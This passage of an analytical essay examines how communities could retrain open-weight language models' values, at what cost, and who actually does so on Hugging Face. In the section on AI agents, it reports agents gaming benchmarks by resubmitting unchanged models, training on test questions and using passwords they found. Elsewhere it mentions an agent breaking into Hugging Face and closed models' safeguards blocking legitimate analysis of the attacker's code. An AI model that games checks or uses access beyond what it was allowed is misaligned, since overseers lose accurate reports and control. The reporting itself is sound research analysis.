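| Estimated total pay | £15,750 | $330,000 to $1.05 million |

The last two rows are calculations. PRISM participants took 70 minutes on average, so at £9 an hour, 1,500 of them earned about £15,750. The Community Alignment estimates assume three minutes per comparison, slightly less than the PRISM average when survey time is included. Neither total covers recruitment, software or the researchers' time.

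If each comparison takes three minutes, 5,000 comparisons, or one per member, would take the community 250 hours. That is only 50% longer than checking the teacher's answers. Each choice among four answers yields three training pairs, since the chosen answer is preferred to each of the others, so the community would have 15,000 pairs.

But the pairs are useful only if the answers differ in the right way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, researchers tried to move two Llama models towards each end of two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. They used the PRISM prompts with three sets of candidate answers:

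- separate answers from one Llama model;
- the original PRISM answers, from 21 different models;
- answers that a Llama model had produced together, with a prompt designed to make them differ.

A judge model based on GPT-4o picked the answer closer to the target value, and the researchers trained on its choices. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the originals hardly more often than chance. Those fine-tuned on the third beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. Even the answers from 21 models by different developers were too similar to teach a value that most of those models neglected.

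This experiment measures learning better than it measures values, because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. On 120 comparisons that people had labelled, the judge matched the labels 86% of the time for the first scale and 78% for the second. Still, the result fits the earlier finding by Bhatia and colleagues that standard preference pairs differ little in values, so a community that collected thousands of members' choices between similar answers could waste all 250 hours.

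Another worry is that people may reward a model for agreeing with them when they choose between answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign of this in the English part of Community Alignment. The chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%. However, these people were paid strangers, and members of a close community might be more inclined to reward a model that takes their side.

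### How a teacher model supplies the data

Cheap retraining methods use very little human writing. For their character training, Maiya and colleagues wrote the constitutions and several prompts for each statement in them, and revised the statements after testing early versions. Llama 3.3 70B generated many more prompts, and models wrote all the answers.

On the assumptions above, an answer from a teacher model costs less than a cent, and one from a community member costs $6.67. The objection to using a teacher model is that its maker supplies part of the values. A community might replace one company's influence with another's while believing it was free of both.

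The neutrality that Bhatia and colleagues attributed to GPT-3.5's replies in WildChat supports this objection, since nobody had chosen to teach it. A community could look for such habits in the teacher's answers and remove them, but some may not be visible. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave teacher models preferences between demographic groups and had them label ordinary tasks that asked for no opinions. Student models trained only on the labelled tasks leaned the same way as their teachers in every combination tested. The strength of the effect varied with the tasks and the student, and it was strongest when the teacher had learned its preferences from opinions about religion.

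*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual set-up for a stranger effect called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on those numbers, and the student may favour cats too. A person checking the sequences would see nothing wrong.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains why this can happen. If the teacher and student start from the same base model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The explanation depends on that shared base, and the effect is most consistent when the models have one. A community can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher from a different family, as Maiya and colleagues did when they used GLM to train Llama, Qwen and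 Gemma models. Such a teacher can still pass on preferences that affect which answers it gives.

Teachers may also be poor at representing unusual views. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that machine-written data tends to leave out uncommon perspectives, because models favour what was common in their own training, and that a student can exaggerate its teacher's biases. A community with a distinctive view of debt or forgiveness might get a blander version of it, while one whose ethics are close to the majority's would lose little.

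### Can a constitution and human review correct the inheritance?

Defenders of cheap retraining can reply that the teacher follows the community's constitution and that members read the results. This is a good reply where the constitution is specific. For example, if it requires the teacher to suggest talking to the other party before sending a lawyer's letter, members can easily see whether an answer does that.

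The teacher's habits determine how the model handles subjects that the constitution does not cover. Ten principles about disputes and debts do not specify how a model should talk about medicine or raising children, although many of the 5,000 answers may touch on such subjects. Reviewers can correct what they notice and add a principle when they find a gap, but they can do little about traits passed on through subliminal learning.

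Models may also not learn a constitution's priorities faithfully. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared the order of priority that a constitution implied for 16 kinds of value with the rankings of models that had learned from constitution-based text at different stages of training. Only models that had seen such text from the start of pretraining agreed with that order more than chance would predict. With just 16 values to rank, no single method differed significantly from chance. This is weak evidence, but still a reason to test priorities between values directly, for example with a case where honesty conflicts with kindness. The researchers also relied on Claude Fable 5 to decide which values their constitution put first, so their measure of success depended partly on another company's model.

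Large companies can inherit values in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that in the final phase the company used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka's notes on Inkling's architecture add that the company used this data for supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training, the stage at which Bhatia and colleagues saw the largest changes in values. Nobody has shown that Inkling took any political or moral position from Kimi, and most of the computing in its post-training went into later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Still, a community that retrains Inkling starts from a model shaped by at least two companies.

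The choice of teacher may also be a legal question. In 2025, the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic forbade customers from training competing models on their systems' outputs. A congregation's assistant barely competes with ChatGPT, but the provider interprets its own terms and can close the account. Open teachers carry less of this risk. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, places no such limit on outputs.

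Some recipes need no separate teacher model. The model being retrained writes several answers, and the community keeps those that fit its principles. Whatever the retrained model inherits then comes from the model the community had already chosen. Only members' own writing avoids machine-written answers altogether, so if members have 100 hours for writing, they may do best to spend them on the subjects where the community differs most from everyone else.

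### Why small runs fail

Published failures show why retraining needs a specialist. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Anthropic's original version used a model with about 52 billion.

Zhang first taught the base model to follow instructions. The model then answered harmful questions, criticised its answers using principles Anthropic had published, and rewrote them. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of these conversations. Next, the model answered each question twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 such pairs with DPO.

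The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. But the model also began to end its answers by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang found that the model had learned this repetition from the rewritten answers, many of which contained repeated emojis.

Its general usefulness also fell, by 9.8% on a test of two-turn conversations. Nearly all of that loss came in the second turn, where the average score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. A community that tested it only on single questions would have missed most of the decline.

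Zhang suggests that small models may be unable to improve themselves because their own output is too poor, but the experiment does not establish this. Zhang did not clean the data and repeat the training, and the 52-billion-parameter model differed in more than size. Chen and colleagues later had AI agents retrain models of two to seven billion parameters, and 74% of the methods the agents proposed used the model's own output. Many of these methods reduced the faults they targeted without a significant loss of measured ability. Poor data preparation therefore seems a better explanation than size, and someone who read a hundred of Zhang's training examples would probably have noticed the emojis.

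The starting model can also affect the result. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke (2025) removed the safeguards from four models with seven to nine billion parameters, then had them criticise and revise their own harmful answers. This worked well for the models built on Llama and less well for the others. The community's specialist would need to try a recipe on several models before paying for the full plan.

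None of these mistakes would have wasted much computing power. The skill is in recognising that a run has failed and working out why, which is difficult for someone who has never seen a successful run.

### Handing the work to an AI agent

An AI agent can now do some of the specialist's work. An agent is a model that can write and run programs, search the web and act on the results over many hours.

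*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents post-train open models. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It had to find or create the data, choose a method and submit a trained model. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests, including school mathematics, programming and health advice.

In one retraining run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model's programming. It collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the training timed out after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and trained the model again. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37%. Using Claude cost $4.62, and the GPU cost at most about $30.

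In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with worked examples in the prompt, and the developers' own finished assistants scored 51.1%. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, and a system running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had reached 39.0%. This system uses a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time to isolate the effect of each change. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% without these aids.

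The comparison with finished assistants favors the agents, because they train a separate model for each test, while a developer's assistant has to handle every kind of task. None of the seven tests measures values. They score answers on correctness or quality, and a community retraining a model's values would have to supply its own standard for a good answer.

Chen and colleagues studied a problem closer to the community's. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU. The agents could not copy answers from themselves or from any larger model.

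For each test the researchers calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and nothing on a third. The ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by neglecting one of the tests.

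The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

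In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A community may therefore need quite little data when someone has already defined the target well.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus a few hundred dollars for GPUs, compared with $18,000 for the specialist in the plan. But the agents need a test score to try to raise, and nobody has built a test of this community's ethics. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model on a single test did not carry over to new situations, so the community would need several different tests. The 300 dilemmas are therefore more important, since they would now be used to guide the training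 as well as check it.

### A new kind of dependence?

Using an agent can create a new dependence, which is more serious with some agents than others. A hosted agent can become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, and its developer can decide what it will help with. The community could avoid these risks by using a system like TrainExplorer with an open model. The community would need the agent only during retraining, so it could keep running its finished model even if the agent became unavailable.

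Dependence on another model is harder to avoid in the scoring. Three members need 45 hours to compare two models on 300 dilemmas. If an agent tried 150 methods, they would need 6,750 hours, far more than the entire plan takes. A judge model would have to do most of the scoring, and the training would move the community's model towards whatever the judge rewards. Members could score a sample by hand and replace the judge if it disagreed with them too often.

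Agents also sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the test. Some agents in the PostTrainBench study trained on the test questions, submitted a finished assistant they had downloaded, or used passwords they had found for paid services. A human specialist could cheat too, but would have a reputation to lose. The community can protect itself by keeping some test dilemmas where no agent can reach them, on paper if necessary.

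### What the community can check

Ordinary members can do the most important tests. They know what a good answer looks like in their tradition, and they need no technical skill to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Testing more dilemmas gives a more precise result. If members judge the new model's answer acceptable in 60% of 300 dilemmas, the true figure for similar dilemmas is probably between about 54% and 66%. With 50 dilemmas, the range would be about 46% to 74%.

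A test of 300 cases cannot rule out rare failures. Even if the model recognises that the neighbour is dangerous in every case, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, if it met 500 such cases a year, it might send five people to talk to someone who could hurt them. Chen and colleagues list measuring rare failures among the problems that still need research.

Cost limits professional researchers too. Bhatia and colleagues tested their models on only 550 questions because of the cost of using GPT-4o to classify the answers. Automatic judging is still far cheaper than paying people to do it, and standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions can show whether the model has lost abilities. A specialist could set up the judging and the tests once, then rerun them after each round of training.

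Other checks need more of the specialist's time, including long conversations in which a user tries to wear the model down, tests of how the model behaves when it carries out tasks, and searches for traits nobody thought to ask about. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a free program in which one AI model plays out difficult situations with another over several turns. Someone still has to write the situations and read enough of the transcripts to know whether the scores make sense.

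A model that uses the right words could also mislead the community. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "performative alignment" for a model that repeats the language of safety without understanding it. The model that quoted scripture but still suggested a lawyer's letter was an example. Members who recognise their own phrases may be especially inclined to trust such a model. As a check, they can remove the greetings and quotations from both answers and compare the recommendations that remain. They can also include tasks that never mention ethics, such as a letter about unpaid rent.

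A good result can also come from values the model already had. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the original model partly followed rules about honesty and avoiding harm, which made it hard to see the effect of training on them. The researchers had therefore added rules it did not follow, including a preference for six cheeses more common in America over six European ones. The community could similarly add a harmless custom of its own, such as a particular day for settling debts. If the retrained model ignores the custom, its kind words about neighbours probably come from the original developer's training.

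## Who retrains open models, and whose values reach users

The plan for a community of 5,000 people suggests that a small group could retrain a model's values for tens of thousands of dollars. To find out whether small groups do this, researchers mostly look at Hugging Face, where people publish open models and the models they have derived from them. Counting the derived models is fairly easy, but learning whether their values differ from the originals' is much harder.

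### Whose models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. The remaining data covered 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site. Someone who downloaded the same model several times in one day counted once.

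Old models distort download counts because software keeps downloading them automatically even when hardly anyone uses them. The researchers therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. The table shows the share of these downloads by the publisher's origin, for the whole period and for models created in its last year.

| Publisher | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
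|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Online or international groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

Control of open models seems to have spread widely. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. In the last year of the study, individuals and online groups had 57.6%, while China and the United States combined had 32.9%. If most of these individuals and groups were retraining models to suit their own values, critics who expect only firms and states to benefit from the release of open weights would be wrong.

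However, the publisher of a file may have changed the model very little. In that last year, the most downloaded account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It publishes compressed copies of other developers' models for LM Studio, an application that runs models on home computers. Comfy, with 5.4%, prepares models for a popular image-making program, and mlx-community, with 2.6%, converts them for Apple computers. Longpre and colleagues call such accounts intermediaries and find that these three received over 22% of recent downloads.

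Two online groups, lmstudio-community and mlx-community, together make up 19.0%, about four fifths of the 23.8% in the table. The category that grew most therefore consists largely of other developers' models in new formats. Nobody has trained these copies towards different values, so a compressed copy of Google's Gemma will probably answer a question about abortion much as Gemma does.

The label "unaffiliated user" can also be misleading. The project's data lists Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, as a user, although the company trains some of the world's largest open models.

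### Measuring concentration

Longpre and colleagues also measured how concentrated the downloads were. One of their measures was the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to study monopolies. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first developer's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. If one company had every download, H would be 1. If ten accounts then republished its model in different formats and each took a tenth of the downloads, H would fall to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, although everyone would still be using the same model.

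To deal with this, the researchers repeated some of their analyses, crediting each download to the developer of the original model. The share of downloads credited to developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20% to more than half. This is better evidence than the table that influence has spread, though it depends on good records. According to a later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, if a model's page named no parent, its downloads were still credited to the account that had published the model.

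Every measure of concentration fell until 2024 and began to rise again in 2025. Counting only models from their own accounts, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, together had 14% of the downloads of recent models.

### Images, classifiers and automatic downloads

Many of these models don't answer questions at all. To learn what people were downloading, Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and had trained annotators describe them. Because the same models often reappeared, this came to 2,875 models, with 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) attributes the 49.6% to just 200 models, which appears to be a misreading of the study.)

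In 2025, models that generate text made up 20.3% of these downloads. Image generators made up 23.0%, and models that sort text into categories or turn it into numbers for a search engine made up 22.9%. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, which is very small for an assistant.

Individuals and volunteers are especially active in image generation. When Stable Diffusion, an open image model, came out in 2022, thousands of people trained small additions to it with LoRA and similar methods. Two of the ten most downloaded accounts for recent models, strangerzonehf and openfree, publish additions of this kind, including one that imitates the drawings of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. An image model can express values, for example in the people it draws when asked for a picture of a judge, but an addition that teaches it a drawing style is not an attempt to change those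 values.

Downloads also do not measure how often people run a model or what they use it for, as the later version of the study states. A single download may supply a company with a million customers or come from an automated software test. The study treats downloads as a sign of relative attention, and they suit that purpose better than the other figures available, but they provide no information about values.

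### What derived models change

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) came closer to studying what people do to the models they download. They collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many derived models carry a tag naming the model they came from, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees.

IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. People had made 18 models directly from it, of which 13 were compressed copies that changed only the format and five were fine-tuned versions. All the later generations descended from two of the fine-tuned versions.

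Laufer and colleagues then compared parents with their fine-tuned children. For languages, they measured the change as

m = 1 − (languages on both lists) / (languages on either list)

If a parent lists English, French and Thai and its child lists only English, m is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the lists are identical, m is zero. Children usually listed far fewer languages than their parents, and the changes were overwhelmingly towards English. Among models that listed any language, more than 75% listed English, while Chinese came second with 4.4%.

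This counts against the hope that each community will adapt open models to its own language. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market for English-language products is strong, and note that Hugging Face is an American company, although they saw no similar shift towards Chinese as Chinese developers joined the site. But a model may work well in languages its developer doesn't list. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer emails may list only English, even if the model still writes good Thai.

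The task changed in 23% of cases, for instance from generating text to classifying it. Licences changed too, usually becoming more permissive. None of the researchers' categories covers values, so a model retrained to favour reconciliation over lawsuits would look unchanged if its language, task and licence stayed the same.

Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If people were mostly fine-tuning models towards their own different outlooks, one might expect models with the same parent to diverge. The finding is only weak evidence that people aren't doing this, because the study measured resemblance from the words in each model's records. Popular fine-tuning software fills in some of those records automatically, which could make unrelated projects look alike.

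Model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, also become less informative with each generation. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models have a card that contains the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Someone who wants to know whether a derived model has new values will often have to test it.

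Researchers could run such a test by choosing 100 popular derived models that generate text, leaving out compressed copies, and putting the same questions to each model and its parent. Asking each of the 550 questions that Bhatia and colleagues used five times would produce 550,000 answers. Comparing them would show how often retraining changes a model's stated positions, and weighting the results by downloads would give a rough idea of how many users those changes reach. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Laufer and colleagues attempted this.

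### Derived models in 2026

The number of derived models has grown quickly, but totals vary widely by source. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that month that its own count was over 300,000.

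Many of these are repackaged copies as well. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen published only 54 of them. If all the conversions are among the 151,448 models derived from Qwen, they make up 19% of that total. Most models on Hugging Face also reach very few people, since 1.5% of its 2.96 million models receive 99.2% of the downloads.

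*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used a stricter count. It followed about 1,500 leading language models and excluded image generators, copies repackaged for home computers, and anything with five downloads or fewer. Most of what remained were models that someone had trained further. Qwen was the starting point for 1% of new models in this count in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

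So even people who train a model further now mostly start with one company's work. How much this matters depends on what they change. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen to write invoices has no reason to alter its answers about immigration, and may leave them roughly as Alibaba trained them. But the training might shift those answers by accident, as the Alpaca dataset did in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Users would then get values that neither Alibaba nor the person who retrained the model chose.

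### Using a model as it comes

Most people may never use a retrained model. Arcee AI, an American start-up of about thirty people, published an open model called Trinity in 2026. An employee who works on how Arcee's models behave writes in Softcoded's *Open House* that the overwhelming majority of users of even a fully open model "will use it exactly as it shipped". Whether they download it or use a hosted version, they get the personality the developer's staff gave it. The employee adds that every hospital or law firm that adapts the model also starts from that personality.

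This is one practitioner's view, and the essay gives no figures. The employee had just joined Arcee from Microsoft, and people whose job is to set a model's defaults have some reason to think defaults matter. But the claim is plausible, because changing a model takes effort and most people want to use the model for ordinary purposes.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, give it some support. They measure the text that models process, which is closer to use than downloads are. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026 the leading sources of open models on OpenRouter were DeepSeek, with 31.1%, and Xiaomi, with 27.2%, both of which train their own models. However, the figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they could miss many small retrained models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its customers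 are a limited group and tend to go there for models they cannot easily get elsewhere.

People who don't retrain a model can still choose one with different limits on what it will do. Hugging Face had to do this in 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. According to The AI Wire, its staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attacker's code, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff then finished the analysis on their own machines with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, which they did not have to retrain.

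Intermediaries can widen or narrow the range of models available to ordinary users, because a model that nobody has converted is hard to run at home. But each available model still has the values its developer gave it.

### States, companies, communities and hobbyists

A few individual projects show more clearly what retraining changes. The costs in the table cover only computing. They are based on the same formula and rental price as the earlier estimates for Inkling, assuming every run succeeds the first time.

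| Project | Who did it | Starting model | Estimated computing cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Swiss public institutions | None | $15 million | Languages, openness and values |
| SEA-LION version 3, 9 billion | Singapore's national AI programme | Google's Gemma 2 | $25,000 | Languages and regional knowledge |
| Exa's search model, 4 billion | A company | Alibaba's Qwen | No estimate | One task |
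| Latxa, 70 billion | Basque university researchers | Meta's Llama 2 | $4,000 for each pass through the text | Language |
| "Uncensored" Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | An individual | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | Under $200 | Refusals |

Apertus is the strongest example of a model with new values, and the only one of the five that does not start from another developer's weights. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages and published the training data and code. For contested questions, they wrote a charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and used it in later training. The charter was written by researchers and not decided by the Swiss public, but public institutions chose the values and could train them in from the start. Few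 organizations other than states and large companies could pay to train a model this way.

Singapore took a cheaper approach. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, but built later versions on models by Meta, Google and Alibaba. For the version in the table, it continued the pretraining of Gemma 2 on about 200 billion tokens, with an emphasis on Southeast Asian languages. The computing would have cost little compared with the S$70 million the government had announced for its wider language-model programme, so most of such a budget can go on data, staff and testing. The aim was a model that handles the region's languages and customs well. A model can accurately describe how an Indonesian family settles a dispute without favouring that way of settling it, so SEA-LION is mainly an example of changing a model's language and knowledge rather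 than its values.

Other governments are paying for their own models. Hugging Face reports that South Korea chose five companies in 2025, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to produce competitive Korean models, and that three Korean models were popular on the site at the same time in February 2026. Hugging Face also finds that people mostly use models from their own region. This suggests that national models reach the people they are made for, though a Korean company's model may still reflect the company's values more than the public's.

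Companies usually retrain a model for a particular task. Exa, for example, wanted its Qwen model to search the web better and had no reason to change its moral outlook. An exception is the search company Perplexity, which in 2025 retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Companies keep many of their retrained models private, so Hugging Face's figures probably understate how much retraining they do. According to The AI Wire, most American models released in 2026 with over 100 billion parameters were also built on Chinese ones.

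Researchers at the University of the Basque Country continued training Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque text. The resulting models, called Latxa, were much better at Basque than Llama 2. The researchers tested them on language proficiency, reading, general knowledge and public examinations, but these tests don't measure changes in the models' values. Those values could have changed, since Basque writing contains Basque opinions. But Llama 2 had learned from about two trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many, and the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues would predict that the smaller dataset has less influence on the model.

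Religious communities can get a model to answer within their tradition without retraining it. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant made by the company Longbeard, finds relevant passages in Church documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. This works well for questions the documents address, but it would help less with a request to draft a letter about unpaid rent, where the user hasn't asked about Church teaching and the model relies on its defaults. None of the projects described here involved a community retraining a model to follow the community's own moral outlook and then testing the result.

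Hobbyists have been most active with image models. One online group, sd-concepts-library, collects artistic styles and objects that its members have taught to Stable Diffusion. It accounted for 2.8% of downloads over the whole period Longpre and colleagues studied, slightly more than DeepSeek. With text models, hobbyists often remove refusals, as in the "uncensored" version of Qwen 2.5. This removes a restraint, as it did in badLlama, without adding a new principle. According to Softcoded, someone with one GPU can strip out a model's personality in a weekend. Renting the GPU for 48 hours at the median price would cost about $163.

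Some hobbyists give an open model a character of their own. One individual's model for sexual role-play had about 256,000 downloads by January 2026. It is built on a DeepSeek model, which is itself a further-trained version of an Alibaba model. The hobbyist chose how the character talks, but users are still likely to get answers shaped by DeepSeek and Alibaba on subjects that the role-play training did not cover.

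## Whether open release moves authority to firms and states

Most of the people who have given a language model new values, or tried to, work for public institutions or companies. Critics of open weights would have predicted this, and their argument runs:

1. Authority that a person cannot exercise is empty.
2. To exercise authority over a model's values, a person needs enough computing power, data, skill and checking to retrain it.
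3. Mainly firms and states have those resources.
4. Therefore, releasing a model's weights moves authority over its values to firms and states.

### The critics' case

The best-known version is *Open (for Business)*, a 2023 paper by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, with a revised version in *Nature* the following year. They object that people apply to "open" AI the promises that the open-source movement made about ordinary software. A single programmer with a laptop can rewrite an open-source program, but AI relies on costly resources "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). These include computing power, data, the labour of people who label and check it, and the software that developers use to build models. Widder and colleagues accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend an AI system, but they deny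 that it does much by itself to spread power in the industry.

Widder and colleagues argue that openness can even strengthen a large company. Meta created PyTorch, a free program that researchers everywhere use to train models. When outsiders build with a company's tools, the company can easily adopt their work and hire people who already know its systems. Widder and colleagues are more concerned with economic power than with the moral outlook of models, but their argument easily applies to both.

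The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument about personal computers in his 1986 essay "Mythinformation". He wrote that owning a computer no more makes a person a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. Winner expected people who already had wealth and position to benefit most from a new technology.

Michael Gurstein's 2011 article *Open data: Empowering the empowered or effective data use for everyone?* describes a more worrying precedent, from a study of Bangalore after the state government had digitised its land records. Companies and wealthier residents had the money and professional help to search the records for weak titles, and they used what they found to take land from poor people.

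A critic who says that release "moves" authority to firms and states could therefore mean either that firms and states gain more authority than other people do, or that other people lose some of what they had. The second claim requires much stronger evidence.

The claim about resources is too broad, since many communities could pay for light retraining. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, similarly argued that smaller models would let far more people create, run and fine-tune AI, and cited a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. But cheaper training also lets a large company do more with the same budget, and it does not shorten the days of discussion a community needs to agree on its values. The critics' claims about skill, checking and the cost of running a large model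 are stronger.

### Authority without a budget

Suppose a national government makes a town responsible for local buses but gives it no money. The town now has formal authority, the recognised right to decide where the buses go. It lacks effective authority, the ability to carry out its decisions, because it cannot pay for any buses. The right still has a little value, since the town could use it if it found some money, and nobody else may set the routes in the meantime. But residents without buses now complain to the town hall, and the national government escapes the blame.

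Publishing weights can help a developer escape blame in the same way. If people ask why its model gives one-sided answers about immigration, the developer can reply that anyone who dislikes the answers is free to change them. Unlike the town, which has a duty to run buses, a community has no obligation to act on a release. But the release can still shift responsibility to people who lack the means to change the model.

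In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished liberty from the worth of liberty, arguing that poverty and ignorance reduce what liberty is worth to a person without taking it away. On this view, publishing weights gives everyone the same liberty to retrain the model. That liberty is worth a great deal to a search company and very little to a village, though it would be too strong to call the village's liberty empty.

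Rawls treated political liberties differently, holding that citizens should have a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence elections whatever their wealth, because otherwise the rich would control public decisions. A critic can argue that authority over a widely used assistant resembles a political liberty, since the assistant affects what millions of people read about public questions. If so, equal permission to retrain it would not be enough. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot is one, since people can stop using it.

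The work of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also supports the critics. He judged people's situation by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. One of his examples is a bicycle, which provides transport only to someone who can ride it. A community that has a model's weights but nobody to train or test the model is in much the same position as someone who has a bicycle but can't ride it.

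But Sen also distinguished between having the power to get what one would choose and exercising control directly. When officials prevent an epidemic, people gain a freedom they value even though they did none of the work. A person might similarly have real power over a model's values through someone else's work. The critics' opening claim is therefore true only of people who can neither exercise their authority themselves nor get anyone else to do so for them.

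### Hiring someone else to do the work

Open release can be valuable even to people who will never train a model themselves. A congregation could decide that its model should suggest reconciliation before a lawsuit, and hire a specialist to retrain it. The congregation would have authority over the work without having the capacity to do it, like a town council that chooses a road's route, hires a builder and can refuse to pay if the road goes to the wrong place. If the weights were closed, even the best specialist could retrain the model only through the developer's own service and under its rules.

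This works for roads partly because anyone can see where a road goes. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 economics paper, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied what happens when the person in charge knows less than a subordinate. If their interests are not too far apart, a manager who has the right to decide but lacks information will often approve whatever the better-informed subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has the real authority.

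A congregation that cannot tell whether the retraining worked is in the same position as that manager. It would keep much more of its authority if members tested the model themselves.

Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, is a more hopeful comparison. Hardly any of its users could change its core, and company employees write most of the changes. Users still benefit when an engineer fixes a security flaw, because the fix is free and nearly everybody wants it.

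People disagree much more about values than about security flaws. If a company retrains a model to be blunter about religion, people who wanted more tact gain nothing. Users benefit from other people's changes to a model's values only if they share those values. A minority with unusual views therefore benefits least and would have to hire someone to make the changes it wants.

### Intermediaries and their interests

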